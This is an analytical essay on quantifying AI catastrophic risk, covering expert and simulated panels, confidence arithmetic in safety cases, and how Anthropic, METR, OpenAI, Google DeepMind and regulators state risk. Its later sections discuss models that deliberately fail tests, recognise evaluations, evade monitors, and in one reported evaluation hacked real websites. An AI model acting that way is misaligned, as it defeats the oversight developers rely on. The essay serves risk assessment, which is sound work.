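Several studies cite agreement between human and simulated experts as evidence that the simulated ones are reliable. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average only 5 percentage points from those of one human panel. But the two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 can't have been close to both. Nobody knows which panel was more accurate, so closeness to one of them shows little more than that the model can imitate a plausible expert opinion.

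Panels can also agree because they draw on the same sources. SPAR-H and THERP agree partly because SPAR-H uses numbers taken from THERP. Similarly, language models learn from the reports and articles that human experts write and read, so the models and the experts may repeat the same error.

Agreement within a simulated panel is even weaker evidence. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that five simulated experts running on one model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same simulated expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After the experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the difference between experts on one model fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Giving one model five different career descriptions therefore does not produce five independent opinions. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging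 uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models, because the final round makes a panel look more certain than it should.

If two panels' estimates of the same quantity differ tenfold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about three or more, whereas agreement between panels, however close, doesn't limit how wrong they could be. In the ransomware study, human and simulated experts differed tenfold on the total risk, so at least one panel was badly wrong. The researchers used simulated experts alone for the other eight scenarios.

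### The case for explicit numbers

People who produce these estimates know most of the estimates' weaknesses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that numbers are still better than words such as "significantly", because they make it easier to see where people disagree and who was wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some attack tenfold and the damage stays the same, the model clearly needs revising, whereas a prediction of "significantly more damage" is much harder to refute. Halstead and Righetti add that intuitive judgements are biased too, and that an order-of-magnitude estimate can guide a decision even when it is imprecise.

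Numerical estimates revealed disagreements in the studies. In the worm study, for example, experts and superforecasters disagreed about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level criminals are. Intelligence reports or experiments could help to answer these questions. If both groups had only given a verbal rating of "high risk", their disagreements would have stayed hidden.

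The ransomware study provides another example of numerical estimates exposing a misunderstanding. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated its questions with language models, the models estimated much smaller ransoms than the human experts had. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts had estimated the amount for victims who pay, but the models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Once the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. The gap came from different definitions of ransom size, not a disagreement about crime, and without numbers nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

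This argument supports using numbers to improve an analysis, but it is a much weaker reason to show them to people who will not see how the researchers arrived at them. Saeri and colleagues call their 10% threshold a reference level for comparing risks, with no objective significance. But they also write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which applies the figure as if it were a measured probability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the general public, gives as its main finding that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. Someone who reads only that finding would not learn that the experts disagreed sharply, or that a slightly different definition of catastrophe could have changed the count.

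## Combining probabilities in a safety argument

A developer may have test counts for some claims in a safety case and expert estimates for others, but the decision to release a system depends on the top-level claim. That decision therefore requires combining confidence in the supporting claims into confidence in the top-level claim. The arithmetic is simple, but the same estimates can support very different conclusions depending on how the supporting claims are related.

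### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way of writing safety cases. Each step must be a deduction, so if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. A step can also have a side-claim, which states what must be true for the deduction to work, for example that a list of hazards is complete.

Barrett and colleagues applied this method to part of the cyber template's branch on novel attacks. The claim is that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within a day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. Each sub-claim needs a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, and the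 step that joins the three sub-claims needs one more side-claim, which makes seven components in total.

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for combining them. The first multiplies the confidences:

*C* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*₇.

The second adds the doubts, where the doubt in a component is 1 minus the confidence in it. Doubt in the claim is then at most

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on made-up values.

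| | Confidence in the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 60% | 80% |
| Revising the safety case | 90% | 90% |
| Taking the system offline | 80% | 70% |
| Joining the three sub-claims | – | 80% |

Every component is more likely to be true than false, but the product of their probabilities is only about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the second rule cannot guarantee any confidence.

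If all seven components have the same confidence *p*, each needs about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. Under the first rule, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9927. Under the second, 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is about 0.9929.

An assessor who justifiably assigns a probability of 99.3% would be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure would take about 400 such judgements without a mistake. Nobody has a record like that for claims about novel AI-enabled attacks. A panel of language models, which Barrett and colleagues suggest as a source of these probabilities, would need one too.

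A complete safety case has many more components. With 100 components, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 50% overall under the product rule, and reaching 95% overall would take about 99.95% in each. The rules also penalise careful work, because a developer who splits a vague claim into several precise ones, each with a little doubt, can get a lower figure than one who leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested raising the result by hand to compensate, but the final number then depends on how large an adjustment the assessor chooses.

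In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always low and hardly reflect the structure of the argument.

### How the parts are related

Both rules assume that the claim needs every part. The product rule also assumes that the parts are independent. The second rule doesn't need that assumption, although Barrett and colleagues list it. The chance that at least one of several claims is false is never more than the sum of their individual chances of being false, however the claims are related.

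If two claims must both be true and each has 90% confidence, the combined confidence depends on how their failures are related. It is 81% if the claims are independent, 80% if they are never false together (the result of adding the two 10% doubts), and 90% if they can only be false together, because of a single shared problem. Monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting down the system may all depend on the same budget and staff, so they may tend to fail together. In that case, multiplying the confidences gives a figure that is too low.

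The three sub-claims also follow a sequence, since staff cannot respond to an attack that nobody has detected. The second figure should therefore be the confidence that staff revise the safety case in time *given that* monitoring worked. Multiplying conditional figures like this gives the exact combined figure without assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that Barrett and colleagues worded their claims in roughly this way, so multiplying the figures is appropriate in this example after all.

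In their new method, the assessor decides how the sub-claims are related before choosing a formula. They illustrate it with three sub-claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
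| All needed, each building on the ones before | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt in the claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. Two assessors could agree on every sub-claim and still report very different results, much as the SPAR-H teams did when they attributed the same difficulty to different factors.

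Averaging needs particular care. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, and confidence that the system copes with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a sensible estimate of how likely the system is to cope when one hazard arises, if hazards arise in those proportions. It is too high for a claim that the system copes with all of them, because confidence in that claim cannot exceed the lowest of the three, 80%.

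Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found problems of this kind when they examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. In one method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They also showed that overall confidence could be high even when one of twenty sub-claims was very weak.

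Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using their method would already have rejected the weak sub-claim, because they check the logic before calculating anything. This answers the extreme cases, but reviewers might still accept a sub-claim that deserves only 60% confidence alongside nineteen that deserve 99%. The average would be 97%, so someone who looked only at the final figure would not notice the weak one.

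### Two lines of support

A developer can gain confidence in a claim by supporting it in two ways. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim lacks support only when both fail. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

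Shared errors can remove most of this gain. Suppose 2 percentage points of the doubt in each method come from a mistake that would defeat both, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as unreachable. The combined doubt is then about 2.2%, more than four times as high as it would be without shared errors. If every error that defeats testing also defeats static analysis, or the reverse, the second method adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%.

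THERP analysts face the same difficulty with an operator and a checker who read the same panel. In AI, two evaluation teams might use different tasks but the same automated grader, or both might test a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Their results could then agree and both be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that adding a backup component that differs from the main one probably makes a system safer, but that it is very hard to show by how much.

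Their method represents doubt about independence with a side-claim. If the assessor is 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, the assessor multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, which makes little sense if the testing evidence is still good. An assessor who falls back on that 95% whenever the side-claim is false would get about 99%. The lower figure is cautious, but it could discourage a developer from looking for a second line of support.

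### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the assessor has set up the argument correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens when that assumption fails. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

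P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose that a safety case claims a risk of one in a million, that there is a 1% chance that its argument fails, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, 100 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. (The worst-case formula for doubt described earlier is the same equation with the risk after a failed argument set to 100%.)

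The table shows how the result changes when someone disagrees tenfold about one of the inputs.

| Claimed risk | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
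| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

If two assessors disagree tenfold about the claimed risk, their results differ by 10% at most. If they disagree tenfold about either of the other inputs, their results differ about tenfold, and if they disagree tenfold about both, about a hundredfold. A developer who spent a year bringing the claimed risk down to one in ten million would reduce the overall risk by less than 1%, so the time would be better spent looking for errors in the argument.

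The inputs that matter most are also the hardest to estimate. To estimate the chance that an argument fails, Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. One statistical model of biomedical publishing implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. It is unclear how well biomedical papers represent safety cases.

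Another approach is to count the steps in the argument. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

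That argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but no one would be here to observe the outcome if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still reach a correct conclusion, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

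For an AI system, that figure depends on what went wrong. If someone added up the test scores wrongly, the system may be no more dangerous than the developer thought, but if the model deliberately failed the tests, it could be much more dangerous. Suppose the second kind of error accounts for only a tenth of the 1% chance of failure but carries a 10% risk. It alone would contribute a risk of one in ten thousand, which equals the overall risk in the first row of the table.

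Doubt about an argument could also mean the risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the claimed risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. The correction matters much less for large risks. With the same two 1% figures, a claimed risk of 10% would hardly change.

They recommend adding independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. They added that stable black holes could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. Finally, if stable, neutral black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the ways the earlier ones could fail. Shared errors limit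 the benefit here too, since all three arguments depend on current physics.

### Whether to state a number

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess an argument's logic before calculating any probability. Reviewers must first be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. If the aim is to justify a particular failure rate, as for some nuclear systems, Bloomfield and Rushby want the claim to state that rate, with evidence and a statistical theory to support it. They calculate confidence in a claim separately from the argument mainly for less critical systems, where a developer has to decide how much checking is worth the cost.

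They also prefer arguments that show why a failure cannot happen. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. This argument is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Developers can seldom make this kind of argument about a language model because they do not understand in enough detail how it works.

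Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of harm from expressing uncertainty either in words or in numbers. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger accident, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to produce, but concluded that trying to produce them improves a safety case. Their example has two defeaters, or specific doubts, about the seven-day claim. The first is that novel attacks made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks, and the second is that pressure to keep the system online might prevent a shutdown. With their made-up values, removing the first doubt would raise confidence from 17% to 25% and removing the second would raise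 it only to 20%, so a team with limited time could start with the first.

This is a reasonable use of weak numbers, because the order of the two doubts may be right even if both percentages are wrong. But Barrett and colleagues worked through only a fragment of a case. They also ranked the doubts with a score that adds the gain in confidence to the probability that the doubt is justified, then divides by the effort needed to investigate it. In their example, the probabilities are at least about ten times as large as the gains, so the gains hardly affect the score.

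In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to show that tests of the finished model have found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but their case for safety rests largely on decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. If an AI safety case leaves out how the developer trained the model and controlled the hazards, better arithmetic would not fix the omission, and even a precise confidence figure would cover only the evidence that was included.

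The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a safety-case framework from the University of York, also draws on established safety practice. It covers the whole system around a model and includes safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. A failure probability could be part of such a case but could not settle a conflict between safety and privacy.

Many practitioners who write safety cases are unenthusiastic about these calculations. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), and some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" or that the methods gave trustworthy results. Some also asked how an analyst could know whether to trust the assessed level of confidence. Assigning a probability to that trust would raise the same question about the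 new probability.

### Defeaters as an alternative

Reviewers can use defeaters to assess confidence without calculating it. A defeater is a doubt that a reviewer raises about a particular claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument, and the developer has to investigate it. The argument stands if the evidence refutes the doubt, but if the evidence confirms it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. In the cyber example, the developer might reduce the model's ability to carry out novel attacks, or give an independent body the authority to shut the model down.

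Until the developer resolves the doubt, the claim it affects and every claim above it lack support, so averaging cannot hide a serious problem. Reviewers who disagree also have something specific to investigate, whereas two who report 80% and 95% may not know why they differ.

The method works only for doubts that somebody thinks of, a weakness it shares with ATHEANA and MERMOS. Developers may also be reluctant to look for reasons not to release their own product, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws.

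It is also hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Some practitioners count how many they have resolved, but resolving 19 out of 20 means little if the remaining one is that the model recognises its tests. Counting also gives developers an incentive to list many trivial doubts.

Developers who use defeaters still have to judge probabilities. They can rarely eliminate every doubt, so Assurance 2.0 allows them to accept some as residual if the risk is small enough. They have to consider how likely each residual doubt is to matter and how bad the consequences could be. They must also consider the total, since ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable even if a hundred are not.

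Barrett and colleagues could not see how to make this judgement for novel cyberattacks. If doubt remains about the monitoring, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks it might miss, and nobody can predict what those will look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that the argument depends less on predicting each attack.

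## What AI developers, evaluators and regulators state about risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their conclusions about catastrophic risk mainly in words. Their documents contain many numbers, but most are test scores rather than probabilities of harm.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several judgements of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI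 risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings show that the risk went up, but not by how much.

The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of tasks ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). The risk from each kind is

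probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents.

This resembles a small probabilistic risk assessment, except that Anthropic states its main claims in words.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities (they can evade oversight) | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
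| Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

Small differences in how people read these words multiply. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm. Multiplying the probability by the fraction of harm not prevented gives 0.3%. Another reader might take the same words to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%. The two results differ fifteenfold even though both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote. ATHEANA reduces this problem in human reliability analysis by giving experts a scale on which "unlikely" means about 0.01.

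The overall rating also combines an estimate of risk with doubt about that estimate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the August report's claims and explains that they imply a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because its uncertainty had increased. This is a sensible precaution, much like the tenfold cut in the reliability credited to Sizewell B's protection system. But readers cannot tell from the word "low" alone whether the company found more danger, which would call for better safeguards, or became less sure of its evidence, which would call for better tests.

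Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Since that is one part of the total risk, the total could not have been "very low" anyway.

### Support for the word "low"

Anthropic supports the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It says each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to support a stronger claim is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. If each left a 20% doubt and all four were independent, the combined doubt would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

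A model that can hide its misbehaviour could defeat several of these lines at once. If there is a 5% chance that the models have this ability, and all four lines fail if they do, the combined doubt is a little over 5%, more than thirty times as high. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the ways it could be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, it also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities did.

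The claims about safeguards raise the same problem of dependence that THERP analysts face when a checker reviews an operator's work. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's methods have already failed to find it, so they will probably fail to stop it too. The objection is good, although "somewhat likely" was not a strong claim.

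For other kinds of misalignment, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would probably catch it at least once. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, a model that tries 30 times has about a 4% chance of going unnoticed. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitor cannot recognise this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of going unnoticed rises to about 23%, and it stays above 20% however many times the model tries.

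Anthropic has missed problems before. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic corrected its February 2026 *Risk Report* and said that similar undiscovered problems now seemed more likely. One such error in a handful of reports is not enough to calculate a rate, but it makes a rate as low as one serious mistake per thousand safety arguments hard to believe.

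### METR's second reading

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, so we can compare two analysts' readings of the same case. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

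Anthropic's case also relies on limits to what models can do, especially in secret, but it relies more than METR does on evidence about alignment and monitoring. If METR is right, the "low" rating could stop holding as soon as a much more capable model arrives, even if Anthropic trains and monitors that model in the same way. The rating could still hold if the evidence about alignment and monitoring is as good as Anthropic thinks. The two ASEP teams in the American study similarly disagreed about why crews would fail.

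The agreement on "low" is also weaker evidence than two separate assessments would be. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The Ispra teams' estimates moved closer together once everyone worked from the same analysis. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers and evidence may reach a similar estimate to the developer's for the same reason.

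METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the risk is low, and reviewers would call it low 95% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it isn't. Learning that the reviewers called it low should raise the reader's confidence only to about 84%.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The public still has to rely on METR's judgement of the withheld examples.

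METR and Anthropic differed more visibly over the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, but someone still has to decide what score would mean that the threshold had been crossed.

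METR had much greater access for that review and for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Better access therefore did not remove the need for judgement, just as visits to the South Texas plant did not stop analysts from disagreeing about its crews.

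An earlier METR paper, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR could reach this finding without believing that the risk was high, because a rating can be correct even if the argument for it is poor. But nobody should then rely on that argument for the next model.

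### Ratings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

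OpenAI's "High" is a level of capability and Anthropic's "low" is a level of risk, so they are not on the same scale. A model could have a high capability for cyberattacks and still pose a low risk if only trusted people could use it.

Google DeepMind's threshold comes closer to a statement of risk. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But Google gives no figure for the probability or severity of that harm, so an assessor applying the definition literally would have to supply both.

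The companies test what a model can do to find out whether it has reached a capability level. These tests can give fairly direct evidence of a capability, but they do not show how many attackers will get access to the model or how much damage those attackers will do. For this reason, Murray and colleagues say that company frameworks measure only the source of the risk.

An outside assessor could make the companies easier to compare by applying the same definitions to all of them. METR piloted such an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate without authorisation.

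### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a numerical probability. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they may express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They also define in advance the tiers of risk they will accept, mainly in terms of what a model can do.

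California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they do not have to state a probability. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could make companies more cautious about publishing figures, since it is easier to show that "1 in 1,000" was wrong than that "low" was.

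New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and neither duty requires a numerical risk estimate. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But if the developer promised to keep risk "low", two auditors could disagree about whether it had done so, even with the same evidence, much as two SPAR-H teams disagreed about whether a task was "highly complex".

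### Proposals for numerical thresholds

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed risk thresholds, which would set direct limits on how much risk is acceptable. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

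The estimates for AI-enabled worms show why this caution was justified. The cybersecurity experts' median answers imply that the AI capability would raise the yearly chance of a worm causing $10 billion of damage by about 29 percentage points, while the superforecasters' answers imply a rise of 10. If a regulator allowed a rise of no more than 20 points, a model with that capability and no safeguards would fail on the experts' estimates and pass on the superforecasters'.

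Jackson and colleagues also want quantitative thresholds but do not propose a particular limit. They recommend building a threshold with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others. They apply the approach to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

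In a simplified, invented version, 20% of phishing messages are convincing without AI and 80% are convincing with it. People fall for 10% of convincing messages and 1% of the rest. The success rate is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%

without AI and 8.2% with it, so AI roughly triples it. If people fall for only 3% of convincing messages, the rates are 1.4% and 2.6%, and AI does not quite double it. A rule that AI must not more than double the success of phishing would then depend on a fact about people that no test of the model can measure. The network does make it clear which fact that is, and researchers could measure it with an experiment.

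Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is much clearer than California's definition of catastrophic risk. The American aviation rule, which Murray and colleagues cite, specifies an event (a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely), a unit of exposure and a maximum frequency. California's definition specifies an event but no unit of exposure or maximum frequency. To set a similar limit for AI, a regulator would have to decide whether to limit risk per model, per company or per year for the whole industry. A limit that is strict for one model could be far too generous if fifty models were each allowed to reach it.

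Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI for checking a risk model. They note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on that risk. The bound is loose, because thirty years without an attack of some defined kind would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability of almost 10%. Those years are also a poor guide to a future in which many more people have capable AI.

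Sorting likelihood into wide bands would require less precise evidence. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) to use bands that span orders of magnitude, as refineries do for their hazards. An assessor would only have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. But the human and simulated experts in SaferAI's ransomware study sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, enough to move a risk into another band. A regulator could allow for such errors by requiring estimates well below the limit, but there is currently hardly any record of real harm from which to judge how large that margin should be.

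## How far the evidence on human error applies to AI

Regulators lack a record of past errors in AI risk estimates, but nuclear engineers have a modest one for estimates of human error. Using it to judge AI estimates takes an argument with four premises:

1. Analysts who estimated human error probabilities (HEPs) disagreed widely, and many gave figures that were much too low for the hardest tasks.
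2. The causes lay in the kind of work they were doing, and would arise outside nuclear plants too.
3. People who estimate AI failure do the same kind of work.
4. Nothing about AI systems makes that work much easier.

If all four hold, a probability of AI failure deserves no more trust than a human error probability until someone has tested it. The comparison is between the two groups of analysts who estimate these probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether a language model fails in the same way as a human operator.

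### The analysts and their work

The evidence for the first premise is good but narrow. The two simulator studies covered about twenty events, all in the control rooms of pressurised water reactors.

The second premise is partly true. Some mistakes were specific to the setting, such as misjudging by a few minutes how long a crew would take. Others could happen in any setting. Analysts divided a task differently from one another, misread the definition of an event, or left out a whole type of failure. After the Halden study, the NRC concluded that better formulas alone would not make analysts agree, because the analysts were putting different inputs into them.

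The third premise rests on four similarities between estimating AI failures and estimating human error. A model's behaviour depends on context, as a crew's does. In both fields, serious failures are rare, analysts choose how to break the problem down, and some of the starting numbers come from judgement. These similarities would be weak support by themselves, because many kinds of risk analysis share them. Stronger evidence is that the same problems have already appeared in AI estimates. Most of the simulated experts in one study misread the definition of ransom size, and two human panels clearly disagreed over the same questions about malware.

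The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because AI systems differ from crews in ways that help the analyst and in ways that hurt.

### Differences that help

An evaluator can run a model 100,000 times on one task. If it fails ten times, the Bayesian method from the Halden study puts the failure rate between about 6 and 16 in 100,000, a range of less than a factor of three. When testers can provoke and recognise an AI failure, they avoid the shortage of data that limited the Halden study, and they can count failures instead of relying on analysts who disagree. Analysts will still disagree about anything that no test of the model can measure, such as how many criminals will use it.

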